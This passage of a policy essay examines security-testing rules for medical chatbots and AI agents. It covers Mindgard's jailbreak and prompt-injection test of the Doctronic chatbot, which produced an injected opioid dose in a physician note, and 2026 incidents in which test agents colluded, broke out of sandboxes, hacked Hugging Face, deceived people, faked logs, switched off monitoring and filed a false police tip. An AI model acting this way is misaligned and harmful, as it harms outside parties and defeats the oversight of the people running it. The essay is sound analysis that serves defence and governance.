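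Decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if it advises health professionals, does not analyze medical images or signals, and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that analyzes scans for tumors is therefore still a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on tools that give a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The exclusion relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, but many physicians in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues failed to catch them.

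A consumer health chatbot cannot use that exclusion, because its users are patients. A chatbot that only encourages exercise or better sleep can qualify as a tool for healthy living. One that tells people whether their chest pain is an emergency looks much more like a device, but its maker can argue that it provides information and is not intended for diagnosis. That argument is harder to make for an AI that also acts on its advice, such as Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah.

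If a chatbot is not a device, section 524B does not require its maker to have a disclosure plan, and a tester has to rely on the company's own policies. Even if it is a device, the cybersecurity rules, like the Justice Department's charging policy, may not cover bad advice that involves no attacker. A tester can still report a problem with a device to the FDA through MedWatch, the agency's program for reporting adverse events.

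### Telling patients about a flaw in medical AI

A tester who finds that a chatbot misses signs of a heart attack should wait much less time before publishing than one who, like MedSec, finds a flaw in a pacemaker. Secrecy has little value because the chatbot's flaw can harm patients without an attacker, and patients can protect themselves at once by calling an ambulance without asking the chatbot. If the flaw instead lets outsiders alter prescriptions through prompt injection, early publication could help attackers, so the tester should give the company time to repair it or turn off the function.

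In either case, the tester should have a clinician check the advice to patients before publication. People who see a headline about an AI giving deadly advice could ignore a correct warning from it, or stop a medicine it had rightly told them to continue. It is safer to tell patients exactly which answers to distrust, and whom to call instead, than to tell them to stop using the product. Nayak's patients similarly needed to know what they would lose by unplugging their monitors.

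A company can repair a chatbot for every user at once, without a clinic visit, but a bad repair also reaches everyone. If a developer trains the model to treat more symptoms as emergencies, the chatbot may send thousands of healthy people to hospital. A stricter filter on talk of suicide could cut off someone asking for help. The company therefore needs to test a repair on both the cases the chatbot got wrong and those it used to handle well, and to keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse. If it turns the chatbot off in the meantime, it should give patients another way to reach a nurse or doctor.

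## The test of Doctronic, an AI doctor in use

Doctronic is a New York company whose chatbot gives medical advice to the public. On January 6, 2026, Utah announced that it would let the company's AI renew prescriptions. Three days later, the security firm Mindgard got the public chatbot to recommend a dangerously high opioid dose in a note written for a physician. Doctronic and the state both replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system, and no outsider could check whether they were right.

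### Utah's pilot

The public chatbot is free, and its users are anonymous by default. Users can pay $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians. Athni notes in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that the company markets the platform as an AI doctor, while its disclaimers state that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine.

Utah's rules don't normally allow software to renew a prescription, but since 2024 the state has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive particular rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces them agrees. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice,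 and some of its rules on telehealth, against the renewal system. It also won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, although Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first of its kind in the country. The AI may only renew drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The drugs it may renew are on a fixed list, which had 192 entries in the signed agreement and about 190 in later reports.

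The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in the patient's condition. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Under the original agreement, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy. They would then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

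### What Mindgard found

Mindgard, a London company that grew out of Lancaster University, sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results. *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the company's testers extracted about 60 pages of the chatbot's hidden instructions. They also got the chatbot to spread false claims about vaccines, recommend methamphetamine for social withdrawal and explain how to make the drug. Mindgard admits it lacked the expertise to tell whether the explanation was chemically accurate.

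The most worrying finding concerned the notes that the chatbot writes before a video visit, which summarize the case for the physician in the standard format doctors use. Mindgard invented a patient with back pain and got the chatbot to write a note that recommended starting OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, at 30 milligrams every 12 hours. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* describes this as triple the typical level for most adults. The dose appeared as the chatbot's own recommendation, so the physician would have no reason to suspect that the patient was behind it. Mindgard also found that the note carried the bad advice into later chats on the same account.

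This note was unlikely to end in a prescription. Mindgard points out that American doctors cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person, and Doctronic told Axios that it excludes controlled substances from all its programs. But another note could recommend the wrong dose of an ordinary drug, and Barrit and colleagues found that physicians don't reliably catch bad advice from an AI.

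Mindgard says that the same attack would work with any medication, but the only note it describes is the one for OxyContin. Its post shows that the chatbot could fail in these ways in January, but gives no success rate.

### The disclosure record

Mindgard published a log of its contact with Doctronic:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Mindgard begins testing and finds the flaws the same day | |
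| January 23 | Mindgard asks the support desk how to report flaws. An employee replies, receives a written report and passes it on | 0 |
| January 25 | An automated message closes the support ticket | 2 |
| January 27 | Mindgard replies that the problem remains and that it intends to publish | 4 |
| January 29 | A second automated message closes the ticket again | 6 |
| March 3 | Mindgard publishes | 39 |

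Doctronic handled the report badly. According to the log, nobody told Mindgard that engineers were working on the problem or asked for more time. The closed tickets don't prove that Doctronic ignored the flaws, because a support desk may close a ticket after passing it on. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure. If it does, it should have made it easier for Mindgard to find out where to send a report.

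Mindgard could also have tried harder. It waited two weeks before contacting Doctronic, and its log shows no contact in the 33 days between the second closed ticket and publication. Mindgard says it shared its findings with "the relevant parties", but the log lists only Doctronic. Utah's AI office would have been an obvious next contact, because it can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would have found it hard to ignore.

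Thirty-nine days is much less than the customary 90, but close to newer limits such as Anthropic's and the six weeks in Europe's code of practice. Doctronic could also change its chatbot for every user at once. It probably could not have made the chatbot immune to manipulation in that time. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that this weakness is fundamental to language models, in which case 90 days would not have been enough either. But 39 days was long enough to warn the physicians who read the notes, or to stop the chatbot from recommending doses in them. It was therefore reasonable for Mindgard to publish when it did.

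The amount Mindgard published is harder to justify. It left out the drug-making instructions but printed much of the text its testers had used to manipulate the chatbot. The researchers told Axios that the flaws persisted, so readers apparently got a method that still worked on a medical service with real users.

Some good arguments support printing the detail. Mindgard has a product to sell, and readers can trust its claims more if they can check them. Doctronic had also closed the ticket twice, and a vague warning might have been as easy to dismiss as the private report. Pavelle himself said the weaknesses were already well understood, which suggests capable attackers would have learned little.

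But people who know that chatbots can be manipulated don't necessarily have text that works on this one. Ordinary patients were in little danger from these flaws unless somebody manipulated the chatbot, so they gained almost nothing from seeing how to do it. Physicians needed to know that the notes could contain planted advice, but a general description would have been enough for that. Mindgard could have withheld the full text from the public, as even MedSec did with that kind of detail, and given it to Utah's AI office and an independent expert, who could then have confirmed the claims publicly.

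### What the testers' limits leave open

Mindgard says its testers used accounts created for the research. They requested no prescriptions and did not try to obtain medicines, open patients' records, interfere with live clinical work or affect real consultations. These limits are sensible and rule out most of the ways such a test could hurt someone. Mindgard does not mention having Doctronic's permission. Neither Axios nor MedCity News reports any legal threat from Doctronic, and Pavelle said the company appreciated researchers' help.

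The limits are least clear for the notes. The testers asked the chatbot to refer their invented patient for a video visit, and Mindgard presents the resulting note as the one the physician receives. Mindgard does not say whether the testers booked the visit or whether a physician ever saw the note.

If a physician did see the note, the test reached live clinical work, which Mindgard says it did not touch. According to the chatbot's hidden instructions, physicians are available within 10 to 15 minutes of a booking, so one could have been preparing to see a fictitious patient while a real one waited. One such note would do little harm, but an automated test could produce hundreds.

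If no physician saw the planted dose, Mindgard did not test the last step of its attack. Its claim that the dose reaches a doctor would then rely on Doctronic's own description of its service. That is decent evidence, but something between the chatbot and the physician might have caught the dose. Mindgard should have stated whether a physician saw it.

It also doesn't say what happened to the false notes. Since the chatbot stores them for later visits, the testers should have listed the accounts they used and asked Doctronic to delete their contents.

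An outsider can't safely test this last step alone. Doctronic could test it by sending notes from test accounts to a physician who knows about the test and has no patients waiting. Without that help, testers have to stop before booking a visit and report that they don't know what would have happened next.

### Which system did Mindgard test?

Doctronic and Utah's AI office both say that Mindgard did not test the system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system takes the medication from the patient's records, checks doses against outside clinical databases and sends anything unusual to a physician. He said that he could convince a chatbot to say something false, but that the system still could not prescribe a drug that is missing from the list.

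This answer is convincing for OxyContin, because the drug is not on the list and the agreement forbids the AI to renew any controlled substance. If ordinary software outside the language model enforces those rules, the pharmacy will not receive a renewal for OxyContin even if a manipulated chatbot promises one to a patient.

The answer is less convincing for drugs that are on the list. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If a patient taking one of them has started to bleed, the AI should pass the case to a physician. If it approved the renewal instead, checking the drug and the dose would not stop the renewal, because both would match the patient's records. Nobody has shown that an attacker could cause this failure, and a patient can also lie to a human doctor, but Mindgard's results are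 a good reason to test for it.

Doctronic also relied on its general AI when it applied for the pilot. Its proposal cites a study of 500 telehealth visits, co-written by both of Doctronic's chief executives, in which the AI's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' plans in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic says in the proposal that renewing prescriptions fits the assistant's current capabilities. The company used the general system's successes as evidence for the pilot, but says that the same system's failures don't count against it. Both claims could be true if patients' safety depends mostly on the extra checks, but then the 99.2% agreement was weak evidence for the pilot.

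An outsider could not settle the question by testing the Utah system. A tester would need a verified identity, a Utah address and a current prescription in their own name, and a successful test could send a real order to a pharmacy. Faking the identity or the prescription would mean deceiving a medical service to obtain a drug, which is much more serious than typing odd messages into a public chatbot. Testing the public chatbot wouldn't settle it either, because its answers can't show what software the pilot uses. Garraghan conceded that Mindgard "would not be able to prove or disprove" that a separate system existed.

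Doctronic could settle it by letting an independent tester attack a copy of the Utah system with invented patients. The agreement already requires the company to keep its testing environment separate from the live one, so it should have a place to run such a test. But the agreement has no clause about outside adversarial testing, or about what Doctronic must do when someone outside the company reports a flaw. It requires monthly reports on approvals, denials and complaints, but a company could file all of them without learning how its system behaves under attack.

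Even if Doctronic is right about the Utah system, its reply has little bearing on people who use the public chatbot. The agreement expressly excludes every other service on Doctronic's website, so the pilot's safeguards don't protect those users. In its proposal, the company said it served tens of thousands of people a day. Doctronic told Axios that a licensed physician reviews any prescription before it is authorized, but that safeguard depends on the physicians who read the notes. The company also has a second AI that monitors conversations for danger.

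### The pilot since the test

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to the report by telling MedCity News that independent red-teaming is valuable and that it had designed the pilot with such risks in mind. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. It also said that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users", which may well be true, but the test was about atypical users.

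Some doctors objected to the whole arrangement. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterward and calling for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. The board only advises the department, so Utah's officials did not legally need its consent, whereas Iowa's may have needed the sheriff's. But in both states, officials did not consult people who were bound to have an opinion. Utah's officials have since set up a joint working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

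Bressman (2026), a physician, objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that companies are defining their own benchmarks and deploying first, with a promise to study performance later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them.

The first results came out in May and covered five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most cases where the reviewing physician disagreed, a second physician thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. Physicians called 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew overly cautious.

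These figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation, and in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, it promises that a third party will validate the company's data. Agreement on ordinary requests is also very weak evidence of how the system handles attacks, because hardly any of the patients were trying to fool it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the May figures will come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

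The state has since tightened the rule for reducing review. The pilot was originally going to leave its first phase after 250 cases in total. Now each group of medications must reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must still approve the change. This is an improvement, but 250 is a small number for finding rare errors. If physicians saw no serious mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The second phase may also be looser than the signed agreement, which has physicians check every case. Fierce Healthcare reports that they will check 10% of cases in that phase.

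In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal seven months into the pilot. The office has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026. According to the office's Q&A, any continuation needs a decision, but no decision is recorded there.

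The wider program is growing. On October 9, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Nolla's AI has more authority than Doctronic's because it is allowed to diagnose mild acne and start treatment with approved creams. The office says that outside evaluators will now vet new proposals on technical as well as clinical grounds. It does not say whether they will attack the systems or whether the public will see the results.

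### Testing away from patients

Testers can learn a lot about medical AI without testing a live service. Pan, Jian and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2025) built AI agents that automatically attack medical language models, and used them on 15 models from companies and open-source projects. The researchers looked for wrong answers under pressure, leaks of private information, biased recommendations and invented facts.

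The first test began with multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, on which the median score was above 80%. For each model, Pan and colleagues took 100 questions it had answered correctly. An attacking agent then had up to five rounds to make the model change its answer. It could choose from six fixed alterations, such as adding irrelevant details, inserting an impossible vital sign or asking which treatment was *not* the best. The models ended up giving wrong answers to 94% of the questions they had first got right. Even the most robust model failed on 69%.

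Exam questions don't represent real patients well, so Pan and colleagues also used 192 open-ended cases with grading rules written by physicians. The agent picked something the model had done correctly, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make it stop. The six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

Models also leaked private information in 86% of scenarios, and misleading cues changed their recommendations in 81% of the tests for bias. Pan and colleagues give somewhat higher averages for both elsewhere in the paper. In a test with fixed questions and no adaptive attacker, widely used models invented facts in more than 74% of cases.

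The attacker could try again after each failure and needed only one success, so the 94% is not the chance that a patient gets a wrong answer. If each round had a 43% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of five rounds would work 94% of the time. Some of the alterations are also exam tricks that few patients would think of. Still, the result shows that a high exam score is weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone pushes it towards a mistake, which is a good reason to distrust exam scores in applications like Doctronic's. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, and anyone can check by running the same kind of test.

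Testing at this scale is also only ethical offline. The study involved more than 100,000 scored tasks. If just 1% had ended in a request for a video visit on a live service, physicians would have received more than 1,000 notes about invented patients.

But Pan and colleagues tested models, and in Utah the software and people around the model matter more. Their results can't show whether Doctronic's software blocks a drug that is not on the list, whether the second AI interrupts a dangerous conversation, or whether a tired physician notices a tripled dose. They also could not have revealed that bad advice in a note returns in the patient's next chat, because that depends on how Doctronic stores its notes. Mindgard found that flaw in one day by using the product.

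Offline tests can measure how often a model fails and narrow down which failures are worth trying on the real service. A tester who knows from thousands of offline conversations that a model tends to accept a false dose needs only a few live conversations to find out whether the dose reaches the note. The tester would need the company's cooperation to find out whether it reaches a patient.

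## AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests in 2026

Mindgard's testers typed their own messages to Doctronic, so they could decide when to stop. An AI agent can work for days without anyone approving each step. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that agents had interfered during tests with outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

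In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on several models. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI left off many of the safeguards on its public products to measure the models' full ability. It gave the agents no direct internet access and intended them to work separately.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between July 10 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

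According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. They also got into four accounts on four other online services, according to an update OpenAI (2026) posted on July 28.

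Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had first thought they were after the evaluation's answers. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route. Agents stuck on these tasks had worked out the flags another way, but they reasoned that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about this scorer. OpenAI was not using one, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

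Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization to continue. DeMercurio and Wynn had stronger grounds in Iowa, because their letter came from officials who might have had the power to let them in. A few agents refused to take part.

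OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave the company's safeguards and security response out of the investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the records. The head counts are probably about right, because the investigators checked them against more than one kind of record. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on the model's summaries.

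OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. The evaluations then resumed. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

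### Claude and the Philadelphia police

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organizations' systems during exercises built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had stated in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

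In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude broke into the real company's system in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop. In another exercise, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. In a third exercise, a newer model worked out that its target was real and ended the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed.

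AISI had a similar problem after deliberately enabling internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Liu and Gold report for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code.

In the Philadelphia case, the model was performing example tasks rather than a hacking exercise. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing these tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages when it came to a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude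 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the dates put the delay at 81 days, closer to three months.

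Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers this case and others in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, and nothing public contradicts that, but it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

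### Instructed and enforced scope

Rules of engagement for human testers rely mostly on instructions. If a contract puts one floor of a building out of scope, the testers stay off it because they could lose their jobs or go to jail. An agent faces neither penalty, so the network or the software has to enforce its scope by blocking forbidden actions, whatever the agent decides. The four sets of tests failed in different ways.

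| Test | Limit on the agents | What failed | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | No direct internet access, and an instruction to use one flaw only | Agents broke out and ignored the instruction | By July 21, ten days after the main intrusion |
| Anthropic and Irregular's exercises | A statement that there was no internet access | The statement was false | From July 27, for the three cases found first, which dated back as far as April |
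| AISI's exercise | The assigned task, with internet access on | Claude went beyond the task | AISI published its report on August 4 |
| Anthropic's webpage tasks | A list of forbidden actions | The list left out forms | October 7, 81 days after the tip |

OpenAI tried to enforce its limit, but the agents got out through a service it had provided for installing software. A barrier is therefore not enough if nobody has seriously tried to break it. Each exception to the barrier, such as this service, needs its own test before the evaluation starts.

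Anthropic's statement about internet access did more harm than saying nothing would have, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. But when Anthropic later altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Truthful instructions are worth giving, but testers still need a barrier that keeps the model from reaching outside systems.

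The Philadelphia test shows the weakness of listing what an agent may not do, since any such list will leave something out. It is safer to list what the agent may do. If an agent is only allowed to read pages, and software blocks it from sending anything, it cannot submit a tip about a murder investigation, even if nobody thought to forbid that.

Even with these limits, the outsiders have not consented. OpenAI could authorize attacks on its own test machines but not on Hugging Face. Anthropic could not have asked for permission in the webpage test, because the pages were chosen at random and nobody knew beforehand that one would belong to the police. A tester who doesn't know which systems an agent will touch should use copies of webpages instead of live ones.

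### Who answers for an agent

A criminal case against an individual would be difficult because the main offense in American hacking law requires intent. No employee chose the outside target in these cases, and there is no public evidence that anyone at either company wanted an intrusion. A case would be easier if someone had known that agents were getting out of the test environment and let the test continue, which is why OpenAI's warnings in May matter.

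The organization that runs the test should normally be responsible for the damage, because it chooses the model, decides which safeguards to switch off, and is the only party that can stop the run. OpenAI also chose the tasks, which included 198 of ExploitGym's 898 that none of its models had ever solved. It let agents with very large budgets work on these for days, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198. OpenAI could have recognized this risk without predicting the specific attack on Hugging Face.

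Responsibility is harder to divide when a contractor builds the test. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude but not an admission of legal liability. An outsider whose database Claude has entered shouldn't have to work out whether Anthropic or Irregular misunderstood the other. It would be fairer to let the outsider claim against either company and have the two divide the cost under their contract. The contract should also name the person who checks that the network is closed.

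A reasonable argument against heavy liability is that it could discourage companies from looking for intrusions. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them, and the two organizations it had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and nobody to compensate. To counter this, the law could make failure to check its own violation and reduce the penalty for a company that finds an intrusion and reports it promptly.

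### California's suit and the European investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the whole community shares. Because these claims do not depend on the hacking law, Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

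According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this is strong evidence for the claim that OpenAI misled the public, although some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's reports support that, but a failing can be unlawful even if other labs share it.

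The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders he seeks could matter more, because they could dictate how OpenAI runs its tests. No court has ruled on the allegations.

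On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such tests as research.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. That could cover the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when it reached Hugging Face's servers. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials, not escapes. Their reading may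 fit the wording better, but under it the Act would apply least to models running with their safeguards off. Even if exempt, the companies would still be subject to other laws, including those on hacking.

### Remedies and their cost to realism

OpenAI is building more isolated test environments, designed so that breaking into one service no longer gives access to the internet. It paused some training and has kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

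Real attackers use the internet to look things up and fetch tools, so a test isolated from it may underestimate what a model can do. Testers can build an imitation internet, but the more convincing it is, the less reason an agent has to believe that a real system is real, which is part of what went wrong in Anthropic's exercises. A sensible compromise is to give agents saved copies of the pages and software they are likely to need, and to treat the result as a lower limit on their ability.

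Live monitoring reduces a test's realism less because it doesn't have to interfere until an agent does something prohibited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

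That estimate comes from OpenAI, which tuned the monitors with hindsight. The agents also must not be able to tamper with the monitors. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, all from small experiments, and Bonta notes in the complaint that OpenAI has since found agents able to switch off monitoring. If testers stop a run early, they don't learn how far the agent would have got, but they can record the attempt and repeat it in a sealed copy.

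Notifying outsiders doesn't make a test less realistic, because the notice comes after the event. Anthropic notified the organizations in its first three cases reasonably quickly, on July 27, after identifying the cases on July 24. But the intrusions were up to three months old by then, and an attacker can use stolen credentials from the first day. If the deadline for notice starts when a company discovers an intrusion, companies can delay notice by not looking, so the rules also need to require a review of the records within days of each test. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told AI companies to disclose unauthorized behavior by agents immediately and called this "not optional". The notice should state what the agent did, when, what it took or left behind, and whom to call, so that a police force that received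 a false tip, for example, can identify which one it was.

Another remedy is to report near misses, in which an agent crosses a limit but harms nobody. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst, according to The Decoder. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement in November that would include disclosure of risks and incidents, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). That disclosure should cover near misses. If OpenAI had been required to report the messages and internet access that its staff saw in May, somebody would have had to investigate them six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

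Companies will worry that prosecutors could use such reports against them, as California is using the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged. Confidential reporting to a technical body would ease that worry, but it should cover only near misses, because the owner of a system has a right to know if an agent has entered it.

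## Where the inherited rules hold for AI and where they strain

The table compares the nine cases on who could authorize the test, what was in scope, how the rules limited harm and who learned of the findings.

| Case | Who authorizes | Scope | Harm limits | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa courthouse test | The state courts, in a building the county owned | Listed sites and methods, with contradictory hours | A letter and phone contacts, but no warning to the sheriff | To the client only |
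| American hacking and copyright law | Whoever controls the system | Areas of the computer open to the user | Federal charging policy protects only testing designed to avoid harm | No set procedure |
| Britain's proposed hacking defense | The law itself, for about 300 accredited people | Scanning internet-facing systems | Stop at the first vulnerability | No condition reported |
| Safe harbor proposals | The company, for good-faith researchers | Systems the company controls | No disruption, and stop if personal data appears | Company first, then the public, usually after 90 days |
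| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties | The company, with approval for private programs | Public: mainly security flaws. Private: jailbreaks | Varies by program. Anthropic allows only the minimum needed to prove a flaw | Timing agreed with the company, or a nondisclosure agreement |
| Britain's defense for testing abuse images | A minister, once regulations exist | Whether technology can produce listed illegal material | Conditions still to come | Nothing in the Act |
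| St. Jude heart implants | Nobody, but MedSec bought its own equipment | Secondhand devices | No known attack on a patient's implant | Public report before any repair, without technical details |
| Doctronic | No permission mentioned | The public chatbot | Test accounts and no requests for prescriptions | Public after 39 days, with much of the attack text |
| AI agents in 2026 | The companies, for their own machines only | Test tasks, which the agents went beyond | Instructions and barriers that failed | Outsiders heard days or months later |

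Security's rules work best when one organization controls the whole system and can repair it completely. Chatbots in public use often fail both conditions.

### Permission from several companies

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot for patients from a software company, which rents the model from its developer through a cloud host. The hospital can authorize attacks on its own parts of the system, but it cannot waive the other companies' terms.

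Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to Claude, including people who use another company's product built on it. It forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". If the chatbot ran on Claude, a tester with a signed letter from the hospital would still need Anthropic's authorization to jailbreak it.

If the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, whoever held the OpenAI account could be in breach as well. Under OpenAI's business terms, customers must not let their users break its policies. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement also forbids customers to bypass its safety measures.

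The cloud host has its own terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that a third-party model may also come with its seller's license. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may automatically check for breaches of the model provider's rules as well as its own. A test could therefore trigger an alert at a company that had not been told about it.

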